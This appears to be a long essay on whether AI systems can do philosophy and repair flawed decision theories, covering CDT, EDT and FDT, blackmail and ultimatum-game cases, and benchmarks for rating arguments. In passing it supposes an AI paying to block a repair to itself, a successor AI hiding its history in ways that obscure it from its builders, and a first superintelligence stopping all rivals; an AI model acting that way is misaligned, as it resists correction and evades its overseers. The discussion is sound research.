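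The claim about philosophy has less direct support. People who learned the standard decision theories found fault with them, and Dai invented a rival theory and later came to doubt it. He also points out that people sometimes notice that a question is unlike anything they know and feel confused, whereas a machine-learning system might confidently apply what it learned in training. This suggests that human philosophy can correct mistakes, but it doesn't show that philosophy approaches the truth. With more reflection, philosophers in different traditions might only become surer of different answers.

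Dai took the idea of a basin of attraction from Christiano, who used it to argue that an AI need not share its overseer's preferences exactly. His reason was that an AI that knows roughly what she wants also knows that she would like it to understand her better. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Dai objects that the overseer may be mistaken about her own values and may not want to hear arguments against them. The AI would then help her preserve the mistake.

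A commenter explained that a philosophical method might avoid this by using its current best idea of what an error is to search for errors in its reasoning. If it started close enough to the truth, it would remove errors faster than it added them. The commenter expected the basin of starting points from which this works to be wide in some directions and very thin in others, so people would have to be careful. Dai asked how careful humanity was likely to be, given that the equivalent of three full-time researchers were studying such questions in relation to AI risk, by his generous estimate.

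### Whether decision theory deserves its priority

In 2025, Dai argued that AI safety researchers had inherited some bad assumptions from Yudkowsky: that metaethics was solved, that decision theory was the most important open philosophical problem, that academic philosophers were bad at their jobs, and that alignment researchers could solve the necessary problems while building a safe AI. Dai thinks the problems are hard. He compared AI companies, which employed almost no professional philosophers, to a company building a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. He admitted that he might not have argued hard enough against these assumptions because they made his own interest in decision theory seem important.

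Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, replied that academic philosophers lacked the right tools. She thinks theoretical computer science, and the theory of AI in particular, finally makes such problems tractable. She also rejected the division between metaethics and decision theory. In her view, explaining what an agent values requires explaining how those values affect its decisions, so a single theory of agents would have to cover both. She agreed that researchers can be too casual about hard problems, but warned against rejecting every new idea just because it does not yet have perfect foundations.

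Another commenter objected that the mathematics would leave out whatever made people care about the problems. A researcher who adopts a formalism may redefine the question so that the formalism gives the right answer. Kosoy replied that she expects no simple answer to what humans value, which she compares to asking for the shape of Africa. But she thinks there may be a fairly simple answer to the more general question of what it means for anything to have preferences, which is more like asking how continents form.

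Kosoy's approach has had clear successes in decision theory. Löb's theorem explains exactly how an agent that reasons by proof can end up taking five dollars instead of ten, which centuries of informal discussion would probably not have revealed. But the theorem does not settle whether to compare winnings among all agents or only among those who see two full boxes. In 2019 Dai himself found decision theory more tractable than problems such as telling whether a physical system is suffering, because one theory has to solve so many problems at once that progress is easier to recognise. He added that the lack of clear progress in recent years was evidence against this.

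*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) presents the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy, like mathematics and computer science, is a science but not a natural one. If he is right, an AI that was good at mathematics and computer science might be good at philosophy for the same reasons, which would make Dai's worry less severe. But if science advanced very quickly, a small difference in speed could still leave philosophy far behind.

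### The optimistic case

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay he wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. He gives odds of "maybe 60%" that it is possible, at least in principle, to create AIs that can work out the correct answers to the moral questions that matter. He doesn't estimate when this might happen, and the 60% doesn't cover whether anyone will build such AIs or whether they would solve decision theory. He thinks AIs would probably get closer to the right answers than humans do, even if they didn't reach them.

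One of his reasons is that work on philosophical questions such as Newcomb's problem does not require physical experiments, so AIs could make progress quickly. He also argues from human evolution that an AI might become good at philosophy as a by-product of becoming intelligent. Understanding Newcomb's problem did not help our ancestors have more children, but natural selection gave people a general ability to reason, which they now use for philosophy. He thinks current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students.

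He admits that this may not happen by default. Reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs more consistent, so an AI with the wrong starting points would remain wrong. The square-root recipe has the same problem when it starts from −1.

His second route is an "escalating ladder". People can usually recognise better philosophy than they can produce, so human philosophers could grade AIs' work and help train AIs that are better philosophers than themselves. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would score the quality of the reasoning and try to ignore whether they agreed with the conclusion. If several different AIs reached the same answer, that would be a reason to believe it.

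He concedes that the ladder might stop working at some level if AIs could no longer recognise philosophy better than their own. A perfect follower of Kant and a perfect utilitarian might also be equally good philosophers and never agree. Small errors could add up. If each generation had a 90% chance of choosing good successors, and one bad choice spoiled every later generation, ten generations would succeed about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Agreement between AIs would also be weaker evidence if the same graders had trained them all.

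The first step needs human judges who can form their own opinions. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman (2026) reports that a number of academic philosophers have embraced AI in their research and that many colleagues sympathise. Using AI could teach these philosophers what it does badly, but it could also lead them to rely on a model's help when they judge its successor.

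The plan that Bentham's Bulldog finds most promising comes from Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI. People would train several superintelligent AIs to follow different rules for forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions and another to simple theories. People would then test the AIs on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and trust the most successful ones on philosophy.

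Bentham's Bulldog accepts that rules that work well for checkable questions may work badly for uncheckable ones, and that some philosophical answers may depend on starting with the right intuitions. He suggests combining the views of several successful AIs so that no single AI's peculiarities decide everything. Jesse Clifton and a co-author raise a deeper difficulty on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that "good performance" gives very little guidance about how to form beliefs or make decisions, and that people also need principles they cannot justify by results, such as a preference for simpler explanations.

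Newcomb's problem shows how little the tests might settle. An AI that favours CDT and one that favours EDT can both predict that people who take one box will leave with $990,000 on average and people who take both will leave with $11,000. They would score the same on forecasting but give opposite advice. The tests could help if one of the AIs had reached its view through a habit of reasoning that also produced mistakes elsewhere. But Shulman's plan requires people to build several superintelligent AIs first, and each would already be making decisions by some rule.

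### Philosophy as humans would do it

Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, thinks people need not solve the great philosophical questions now, or even be confident about how to solve them. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he argues that people have always had to take the next few steps without knowing where the path leads, and that many philosophical mistakes do not do lasting damage.

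He still thinks AIs need to be good at philosophy, because they will meet situations unlike any in their training. Philosophy is one way people decide how an old concept applies to a new case. For some questions, especially in ethics, there may be no objectively correct way to do this. He therefore wants AIs to reason in ways that humans would endorse on reflection, which is what he means by "human-like". He names decision theory as an area where the wrong approach could plausibly be catastrophic, because of what might happen when AIs negotiate or come into conflict.

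Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's ability to do human philosophy from its disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the ability, since an AI that is better than humans at everything is also better at human philosophy. But it might reason in some other way when it makes its own decisions. Dai is also worried about the ability itself, because an AI could become better than people at most things, including building new AIs, while remaining poor at philosophy.

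Carlsmith would begin with AIs that follow instructions and don't escape human control, and later use them to help with the harder philosophical problems. He also recommends training AIs on good examples of philosophical reasoning, especially from people facing real decisions, and studying how AIs reason when they have time to reflect. He accepts that philosophy may be unusually hard to evaluate. Researchers can test a forecasting method on short-term predictions, but they never get such feedback in ethics.

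He also admits that some problems cannot wait. An AI will have to avoid manipulating people from the start, though philosophers do not fully understand what manipulation is. Often it could not just ask people, because their answer might depend on how it phrased the question.

Dai replied that Carlsmith had not given enough weight to the difficulties. Human feedback is slow and expensive, and people's judgements may be unsafe to rely on once a superhuman AI is trying hard to score well on them. He also pointed out that much of human philosophy, including some of its methods, must be wrong because philosophers disagree so much. This makes it harder to say which humans an AI should imitate. Its builders could impose their own tradition on everyone else or try to reproduce every tradition, and Dai finds neither acceptable.

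If AIs turn out to be strong at everything except philosophy, he fears people will notice too late to stop. He later saw one narrow way out, which is for the AIs themselves to recognise that they are bad at philosophy and understand why that is a reason to pause. He expects them to lack this understanding by default too, but thinks it may be somewhat easier to teach than philosophy.

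## Would an AI with a flawed decision theory repair it?

The founders of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, expected the first powerful AI to start out with many faulty parts, which it would find and replace by studying its own workings. In an online discussion, Eli Tyre asked why its decision theory would be an exception. Human researchers had noticed that some decision rules let other agents exploit whoever follows them. A self-improving AI could presumably notice this too, then look for a better rule and switch to it.

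The AI would probably fix some of the faults in its decision theory. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) has good reasons, by the standards of CDT, to stop following it. But it also uses CDT to choose the replacement, so some faults will seem not worth fixing, even if the agent knows exactly how much it will lose by keeping them.

### Repairs that an agent following CDT would make

Suppose an agent following CDT learns that somebody is about to copy it, and that it will then play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If it does nothing, both will defect and the agent will get a payoff of 1. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will inherit the new program, both will cooperate and the agent will get 2. Rewriting itself beforehand causes the copy to cooperate, so the benefit counts under CDT and the agent does it.

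Soares and Fallenstein then suppose that the agent misses this chance and can next rewrite itself only after the copying. Its goals and the game are the same as before, but changing its own program no longer changes the copy's. Under CDT the agent then has no reason to cooperate, so it leaves its program alone, and both defect.

CDT is therefore not reflectively stable, meaning that an agent following it would choose to replace it. The agent can foresee that it will later judge its options by what it can cause at that point, and that this will sometimes lose it money. It would rather keep judging by what it can cause now. So it adopts Son-of-CDT, which is roughly the rule "from now on, do whatever would have been best to commit to at the moment of the change, counting only what that commitment would cause".

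The agent is also selective about what it changes. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering it two binding commitments. It accepts the first, which would make it take only box B in Newcomb's problem, because committing before the prediction is made will cause the predictor to fill that box. The second would stop it from smoking in the smoking lesion problem, and it declines because giving up smoking would do nothing to prevent the cancer. If all decision problems were like these two, it would hardly matter that the AI had started with CDT.

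### Blackmail by someone who has the old code

Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail is a harder case. An AI has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher can predict perfectly what an AI will do once she has its source code. She has written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the AI at least $150 million each. If she releases it, it will stay dormant for a day and then activate unless the AI has paid $100 million. She dislikes risk, so she will release it only if she is confident that the AI will pay.

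Once the virus is out, an agent following CDT pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent were sure to refuse, she would not release the virus, and the agent would lose nothing.

Suppose the agent can rewrite itself before she copies its code. If it adds a rule of refusing, she will find the rule in the code and won't release the virus. The change causes her to hold back, which saves the agent $100 million, so the agent makes the change.

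Now suppose she already has the original code, a variant that Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail. The agent can still rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. She knows this, so she uses the old code to work out whether it will. The agent's loss, in millions of dollars, depends on what it does and what she predicts:

| | She predicts the change | She predicts no change |
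|---|---|---|
| Agent makes the change | 0 | 150 |
| Agent does not | 0 | 100 |

Nothing the agent does now can alter the code she is reading, so under CDT it treats her prediction as fixed. If she predicts the change, the agent gains nothing by making it. If she predicts no change, making the change costs the agent an extra $50 million, because it will then refuse to pay and the virus will activate. So the agent doesn't make the change, she predicts this, and it loses $100 million.

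An agent following a logical decision theory notices that a perfect predictor can't be wrong, which leaves only two possible outcomes. It loses nothing if it makes the change and $100 million if it doesn't, so it makes the change.

A CDT agent might even pay to avoid the repair. If the agent assigns probability r to her predicting no change, it expects the repair to cost it $50r million. If it is certain of that prediction, it will pay $49 million to stop someone from installing the repair.

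Making the change earlier would not help either, because son-of-CDT's response depends on which version of the code the blackmailer has read. It refuses to pay a blackmailer who has read the new code, but pays one who has found an old backup. A company that builds an AI would probably keep old versions, and anyone who stole one could exploit the AI long after it had rewritten itself.

Soares and Fallenstein consider a partial fix in which the agent chooses a whole policy but still judges policies by what they cause. This agent refuses to pay in Counterfactual Blackmail but still pays in Retro Blackmail, because no policy it adopts can affect the old code. To refuse there, it would also have to recognise that the old code and its own reasoning will reach the same answer. An agent using their proof-searching version of updateless decision theory does recognise this, proves that a policy of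 refusing loses nothing, and refuses.

Refusing can be the better policy even if the researcher is not a perfect predictor. Suppose she always blackmails an agent that would pay, and with probability e mistakenly blackmails one that would refuse. The refuser then loses 150e million dollars on average and the payer loses 100 million, so refusing is better as long as e is below two thirds. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 in damage. In that case, refusing is better only if the blackmailer makes this mistake less than 0.1% of the time, so refusal is not always the better policy, even under a logical decision theory.

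### Turning down a remedy that costs a dollar

An agent following CDT can also misjudge a remedy offered to it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an old story about Death. Death meets a woman in Damascus and tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted perfectly whether she will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he will be waiting in the right city. She values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs $1,000. Since she will die either way, she should stay and save the $1,000.

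If she follows CDT, she treats Death's location as something her choice cannot affect. When she expects to stay, she concludes that he will be in Damascus and that she should flee. When she expects to flee, she concludes that she should stay. One proposed way to end this cycle is to settle on probabilities that make the two options look equally good. She then gives staying a probability of 50.05%, so she thinks there is a 50.05% chance that Death will be in Damascus:

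- stay: 0.4995 × $1,000,000 = $499,500
- flee: 0.5005 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $499,500

Now someone offers her, for $1, a truly random coin whose result Death cannot predict. If she lets the coin decide, she will have a real 50% chance of surviving. But she values tossing it at 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, the same as her other options, so she refuses to pay the dollar.

She knows that Death will find her if she chooses without the coin, but she mistakenly leaves this out when she calculates the value of each choice. An AI with the same fault could predict events very well and still turn down a remedy with only a small drawback, so greater intelligence would not necessarily lead it to a better decision rule.

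### What an agent following EDT would commit to

EDT has a different weakness, which Soares and Fallenstein illustrate with Evidential Blackmail. An AI owns shares in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who is again a perfect predictor, finds out whether there will be a scandal. She then sends the AI a message asking for $100 million, but only if exactly one of these is true:

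- there is no scandal, and the AI will pay
- there is a scandal, and the AI will refuse

The message explains all this. An agent following EDT reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Before anyone knows whether a scandal is coming, the average losses in millions of dollars are:

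- an agent that pays: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2
- an agent that refuses: 0.996 × 0 + 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

The agent that pays suffers just as many scandals as one that refuses. It receives the message only when there is no scandal, and it pays $100 million each time. An agent following CDT refuses because it sees that paying cannot affect whether there is a scandal.

Some defenders of EDT argue that an agent who knows itself well enough will not choose actions just because they would be good news. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that self-knowledge doesn't help in this case, because the agent pays even if it knows in advance that it will pay.

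Before the message arrives, however, an agent following EDT would commit to refusing. The commitment would give it no evidence about the scandal but would reduce its expected loss from $100.2 million to $0.6 million, so it would pay up to $99.6 million to make it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats much of the dispute between decision theorists as one about commitments, and here the commitment an agent following EDT would choose is clearly better than the act it would choose later.

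Under EDT, whether an agent would commit to refusing depends on what it has already learned. Once it has the message, it is too late, because the commitment would then be evidence of a scandal. In Retro Blackmail, an agent following EDT would treat its choice as evidence about what the researcher will predict from the old code. It would therefore make the change that an agent following CDT declines, as long as it had not yet seen the virus released.

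| Would the agent adopt a rule of refusing in the virus case? | Starting from CDT | Starting from EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release, if she will read the new code | yes | yes |
| Before the release, if she has only the old code | no | yes |
| After the release | no | no |

Two AIs that start with different theories may therefore still disagree after each has rewritten itself as well as it can, so the starting theory can matter even if neither AI keeps it for long.

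### Whether a stable rule is a good one

Yudkowsky and Soares write that functional decision theory (FDT) is reflectively stable in fair problems, "so far as we know". A problem is fair, roughly, if the outcome depends on what the agent does in it and not on how the agent decides. An FDT agent that receives a blackmail letter doesn't want to switch temporarily to causal decision theory (CDT), because it reasons that blackmailers would target agents whose decision procedure would make that switch.

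Yudkowsky and Soares have not proved this claim, and they don't have an exact definition of a fair problem. Suppose somebody copies an agent that follows FDT and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Agents that follow FDT will always lose, while others may win. Intuitively, the game is unfair to FDT, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to adjust such games in general so that they test every theory equally. They would have to work that out before they could prove the claim.

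Stability alone would not show that a rule is good. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the rule "always choose the action that comes first in the alphabet". An agent following this rule would choose "keep the rule" over "replace the rule". Son-of-CDT is a more serious example, because an agent that has adopted it has no reason to change it again, but will still pay a blackmailer who has an old backup.

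The lack of stability may not be a fault either. Schwarz reports the standard view that it is sometimes better to be irrational, and blackmail is his first example. On this view, a CDT agent that makes itself refuse blackmail is rationally choosing to act irrationally later, because other people will then treat it better, and is not correcting an error. Paying the blackmailer who has the old backup is also rational, since by then the agent is only making the best of a bad situation. Levinstein and Soares disagree. They give a case in which the best action is "causally dominated", meaning that another action does better no matter how things stand with the facts the agent cannot influence.

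This is the dispute over whether to judge acts or agents, and self-modification does not resolve it. But if the people who build an AI depend on its money, they may prefer one that keeps its $100 million, whether or not philosophers call it rational.

### The ultimatum game

In a 2018 Facebook discussion, Yudkowsky argued that an AI following CDT would be exploitable in a more general way and could not fix this by rewriting itself. His example was the ultimatum game, in which two players have one chance to divide $10. The proposer offers a split. If the other player accepts, each gets the agreed share, and if the other player refuses, both get nothing.

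*Ultimatum Game*, an online explainer, compares the theories when offers are in whole dollars. A CDT responder accepts $1, because $1 is better than nothing. An EDT responder does the same, because once the offer has arrived, refusing it would only be bad news. A responder following a logical decision theory also considers how its policy affects what the proposer will offer. If it refuses everything below $9 and a CDT proposer can predict this, the proposer offers $9, because keeping $1 is better than getting nothing. If the players can divide the $10 down to the cent, the logical agent can hold out for $9.99.

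People do neither. In the experiments that *Ultimatum Game* describes, 85% of proposers offered at least $4. Responders accepted 79% of $4 offers but only 20% of $1 offers. So even in a game played only once, a proposer would earn an average of 0.79 × $6 = $4.74 by offering $4, compared with 0.20 × $9 = $1.80 by offering $1.

Michael Cohen, who said he agreed with MIRI on almost everything else, asked why an AI following CDT couldn't solve the problem in advance. If no other powerful AI existed yet, it could replace itself with an agent that couldn't be exploited. For instance, it might build a successor that never offers more than one cent.

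Yudkowsky answered that the rival would ignore the attempt. If the rival would give in to a stubborn successor, an AI following CDT would foresee this and build one, and the rival would get one cent. If the rival would instead refuse anything below $9.99 from any successor, a stubborn successor would earn nothing and a compliant one would earn a cent, so the AI would build a compliant one and the rival would get $9.99. The rival therefore does better by holding out. The AI following CDT treats the rival's policy as a fact to adapt to, and does not see that the rival chose the policy because the AI would adapt.

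This goes further than Soares and Fallenstein's result that Son-of-CDT does well in problems that begin after the change. The researcher in their problem only predicts what the AI will do and acts on that prediction. The rival agent in Yudkowsky's argument also chooses how to respond to other agents' commitments, so it doesn't have to reward the AI for committing first.

Much depends on whether logical agents would behave like this. *Ultimatum Game* notes that nobody has formally derived what two of them would do when they meet, since each would like to have committed to $9 before the other. Yudkowsky has informally suggested that a responder who thinks $5 is fair should accept lower offers, but rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. For example, if the responder accepted $4 with a probability of 83%, the proposer would earn 0.83 × $6 = $4.98 on average, slightly less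 than by offering $5. A self-improving AI looking for the right way to bargain would therefore have to do more than rediscover a known rule.

A commenter in another discussion raised a further difficulty. If a boulder rolls towards your car, you swerve, because refusing to give way will not change what boulders do. So agents have a reason to make themselves look like boulders, or never to model anyone else in detail. *Ultimatum Game* replies that you should not treat a designed robot like a natural object. You would not refuse a field's harvest because the field gave you an unfair share, but if you gave in to stubborn robots, people would build more of them. An agent can apply this advice only if it can tell which one it is facing.

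### Whose successor it is

Cohen was not convinced that a rival could define which agents count as successors of an agent following CDT. Everything the AI does affects which agents exist later, and it can create new agents in many ways. If the rival treats any kind of new agent fairly, an AI following CDT will build that kind. If the rival treats none of them fairly, it must mistreat every agent created after the first one that followed CDT. Some humans have already followed CDT, so this would include everybody. Cohen also asked what would happen to an AI with a logical decision theory if an ancestor of its human creator had followed CDT.

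Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to build, and that it is as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen still thought it could be almost anything, depending on which adversaries the builder expected to meet. Both have a point, because Soares and Fallenstein give a general recipe for the successor's rule, but under that recipe the successor does whatever would have been best to commit to, which depends on who else is likely to be around.

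Instead of tracing anyone's ancestry, the rival could ask whether the builder would have built something more compliant if it had expected the rival to hold out. If so, the rival gains by holding out. A human who followed CDT centuries ago did not design her descendants with this rival in mind, so the rival would have no such reason to hold out against them. But to apply this test, the rival would need to know a great deal about how the builder made its choice.

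Linda Linsefors objected in the same discussion that the rival has to know the successor's history, which the successor can try to hide. The successor could pretend that it had always followed a logical decision theory, or just leave the rival unsure. An AI following CDT would see the value of this, because hiding its history causes the rival to treat it better.

A simple calculation suggests when the disguise would work. Suppose the rival assigns probability s to the stranger being a CDT agent's successor. If the rival holds out for $9.99, such successors give in and everyone else walks away, so it earns 9.99s dollars on average. If it settles for an even split, everyone accepts and it earns $5. It therefore holds out only if s is above about 0.5. A disguised successor would be fairly safe if most AIs had started with a logical decision theory, but not if most had started with CDT. Hiding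 its history might also make the successor harder for its own builders to inspect.

Cohen's last objection was that the first superintelligent AI might have no rivals. If it had no limits on what it could do, it would stop anyone from ever building an AI that could challenge it. He put the chance that an aligned AI following CDT would secure humanity's future at more than 99%. He also acknowledged that resting his case on this objection would concede much of the argument about exploitability.

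This is the strongest reason to think that an unrepaired fault might do little harm, and Yudkowsky allowed that a bounded-task AI could plausibly get away with using CDT. But preventing rival AIs would still leave others who can predict the AI. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of programmers who know its inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. The programmers may also have its original code. There could also be agents too far away for the AI to affect. One commenter pointed out that an agent following CDT would not rewrite itself to cooperate with copies beyond its causal reach, because doing so would not cause it any benefit. Missing such deals seems a much smaller loss than losing control of the Earth, though it could still be large if the distant agents had a lot to offer.

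### Whether different AIs would converge

One participant in the discussion of Tyre's question saw no reason to expect all sufficiently intelligent agents to arrive at the same decision theory, since an agent following CDT rewrites itself into something different from what an agent following EDT would choose. He compared decision theories to values. Intelligent agents should come to agree about how far away the Moon is, because whoever is wrong will learn from the evidence, but an intelligent agent that wants paperclips has no reason to start wanting something else.

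Another participant found this very hard to believe and asked whether greater intelligence would at least reliably lead agents to cooperate with their copies. Someone replied that an agent following CDT would rewrite itself to cooperate with copies. Someone else added that it would do so only with copies whose behaviour its commitment could cause.

The sceptic accepted that agents would not all converge, but said the same is true of beliefs about facts. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and it lands heads ten times in a row. The evidence favours the two-headed coin by 1,024 to 1.

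| Initial probability of two heads | After ten heads |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0% | 0% |

The first two observers come to agree, while the third will never change her mind, however often the coin lands heads. The sceptic expects decision theories to form similar classes, within which agents converge. He guesses that all actual minds will fall into one class, though he is not confident.

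Relying on an AI that starts with pure CDT is a problem because the AI gives no weight to non-causal dependence when it compares its options, much as the third observer gives no weight to the two-headed coin. So by the AI's standards, even the winnings of people who take one box in Newcomb's problem do not count against CDT.

An AI that was unsure which decision theory was right could behave differently. In Retro Blackmail, suppose the AI assigns probability q to a logical decision theory and 1 − q to CDT. Making the change saves $100 million under the logical theory and costs at most $50 million under CDT. An AI that weights the theories by their probabilities makes the change if 100q > 50(1 − q), or q > 1/3. Uncertainty can therefore lead an AI to make a repair it would refuse if it were sure of CDT, but a small amount may not be enough.

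Builders may not fully control an AI's initial views on decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* gives initial evidence that training can make a language model more sympathetic to CDT, even in abstract discussion.

The sceptic also doubted that values and decision theories are separate enough to compare. People, and probably any AIs they build, have only a partial idea of what they want, and working out the rest takes a lot of reasoning about evidence and choices. If so, two AIs with the same initial goals but different decision theories might end up wanting different things. The starting theory would then matter more, unless the theories converged.

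### Avoiding contested theories

The participant who compared decision theories to values also suggested a way to handle the disagreement. People might build AIs that try to avoid actions that rely on decision theories humans might reject on reflection, and that help humans work out which theories they accept. He called such AIs "decision-theoretically corrigible" (a corrigible AI lets people correct it). He had no opinion on whether this was more or less promising than the same approach to values.

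This approach should work well when the theories agree or the AI can wait. An AI following it would not permanently rewrite its decision rule based on CDT alone, so it could avoid locking in Son-of-CDT before anyone had examined it. It could also tell people when two theories disagree about an action and ask which they prefer.

Blackmail is harder because the AI may have no neutral option. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying and the logical theories recommend refusing. Doing nothing for a day amounts to refusing. The AI could ask its overseers, but then the researcher would only need to predict what they would say. If she expected them to panic and pay, she would release the virus. The overseers would have to decide in advance how to respond to blackmail, and make sure that anyone studying the AI could find out their decision.

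## Could people tell whether an AI's answer was right?

An AI that consults people before relying on a contested decision theory is safe only to the extent that they can judge what it tells them. Wei Dai's worry about flaws applies to this judgement, because without a definition of what counts as a flaw in a decision theory, people could search for a long time, find none, and still be unable to rule them out.

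An unsuccessful search is still some evidence. Suppose an AI proposes a theory, and people think it is as likely as not to have a serious flaw. They also think that, if there is a flaw, there is an 80% chance that they would recognise it in a thorough search and a 20% chance that they never would. They search thoroughly and find nothing. The probability that the theory has a flaw is then:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

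This figure is well below 50%, but more searching of the same kind will not lower it further, because people would not recognise the flaws that remain.

In most engineering, failures make up for such blind spots. If a bridge falls down, everybody agrees that something was wrong with it. But if an AI pays a blackmailer $100 million, everybody can see the loss, and Schwarz and the defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) would still disagree about whether the AI chose badly.

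### Two ways of comparing earnings

An obvious remedy is to ask the AI for the rule that earns the most. Schwarz's objection to this test concerned transparent boxes, but the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem has the same difficulty. Suppose 500 people take one box, 500 take both, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group:

| | Took one box | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Box B full | 495 people, $1,000,000 each | 5 people, $1,001,000 each |
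| Box B empty | 5 people, $0 each | 495 people, $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Whether box B is full or empty, the people who took both boxes got $1,000 more. On average, they got $979,000 less.

Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. A hospital can have a better survival rate than its rival for mild cases and for severe cases, but a worse rate overall because it treats more severe cases. A patient should still choose that hospital, since her choice doesn't affect how ill she is. Causal decision theorists read the table the same way. They compare people whose box B had the same contents, because the choice doesn't affect what is in the box. One-boxers reply that the contents do depend on how a person chooses, so the overall average is the right comparison.

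Nozick set out both lines of reasoning in 1969, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) traces the disagreement to whether the prediction would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. Two-boxers assume it would not, and one-boxers assume it would. The paper concludes that both are rational in different ways. If so, no record of winnings could show which of them is right, because both expect the results in the table. But that conclusion is little help to someone who has to build an AI that acts on one assumption or the other.

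Even people who accept that one-boxers do better may want a reason beyond the winnings to think one-boxing is right. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls himself a one-boxer and notes that one-boxers always walk away richer. He thinks the real problem is to explain how taking one box could be rational when the million dollars is either in the box or not.

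His explanation is that you could base your choice on anything, such as whether an obscure childhood friend's name had an even number of letters. A reliable predictor would therefore need a simulation of you so detailed that it amounted to another copy. While you are thinking about the boxes, you can't tell whether you are the original or the copy. Suppose you think the chances are equal, and you care about what the original wins. If you are the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box B. If you are the original, it costs you $1,000. The expected lead of one box is:

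0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

On this account, even an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) has a reason to take one box. But the argument would not apply to a predictor who guessed from, say, what you had written about Newcomb's problem.

Anyone who asks an AI which rule earns the most must therefore say which people to compare, but choosing the comparison is a large part of what she wanted the AI to work out. If she leaves that choice to an AI that follows CDT, it will hold the contents of the box fixed and report that taking both boxes earns more.

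### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

People may be better at judging arguments than at judging theories. The ladder of AI graders that Bentham's Bulldog proposes depends on people recognising better philosophy than they can produce. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) make the related claim in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that people disagree less about the quality of a philosophical argument than about the answer to the question it addresses, especially if the argument responds to a particular text. For example, philosophers disagree about utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one that produces the most total welfare. But they can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare is nearly irrelevant to a text that defends the view only for finite amounts.

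Cooper and her colleagues collected 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects including decision theory, ethics and AI safety. They rated each critique on several scales, such as whether it was correct and how central its target was, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 1. One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia thinks that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
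2. Aunt Dahlia is never wrong about anything.
3. So Bertie ought to marry her.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what somebody believes. Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, a language model from 2025, gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the hidden moral claim is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1.

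The raters agreed closely without first settling whether facts can ever imply moral conclusions. But Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, while the others rated far fewer, and most of the raters wrote the paper together. They may share blind spots, which is Dai's worry.

Even a perfect judge of arguments would not necessarily know which theory to accept. The smoking lesion is a good objection to evidential decision theory (EDT), and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy is a good objection to causal decision theory (CDT), but somebody still has to decide which objection matters more. Cooper and colleagues think that judging arguments helps people reach conclusions, and cite as evidence that people usually use arguments for this purpose. That is reasonable, but people on both sides of Newcomb's problem have used arguments this way since 1969 and still disagree.

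In a 2025 study, letting models reason at length before rating a critique made little difference to their accuracy. Models were scored on how often and how badly they ranked two critiques in the wrong order, with lower scores being better. Random ratings scored 0.173, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 0.080. Extra reasoning improved Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.090 to 0.086 but worsened Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers guessed that models had learned to reason mainly on mathematics and coding problems, and that this skill did not carry over to rating critiques.

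Models have improved since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines a larger set of 1,461 rated arguments with two other tests. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scores 73.6 out of 100, and scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. The researchers also showed one model their rubric and some arguments that people had already rated, then had it rate new arguments written by another model. They report that its ratings were fairly accurate. This is close to one rung of the ladder that Bentham's Bulldog describes, though people still supplied the examples.

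The higher rungs would be hard to measure this way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, scores models by how closely their ratings of the arguments correlate with the experts' ratings. The experts don't always agree, so the benchmark's makers expect even ideal ratings to score only about 85 out of 100. A model would lose points for avoiding a mistake that all the experts had made.

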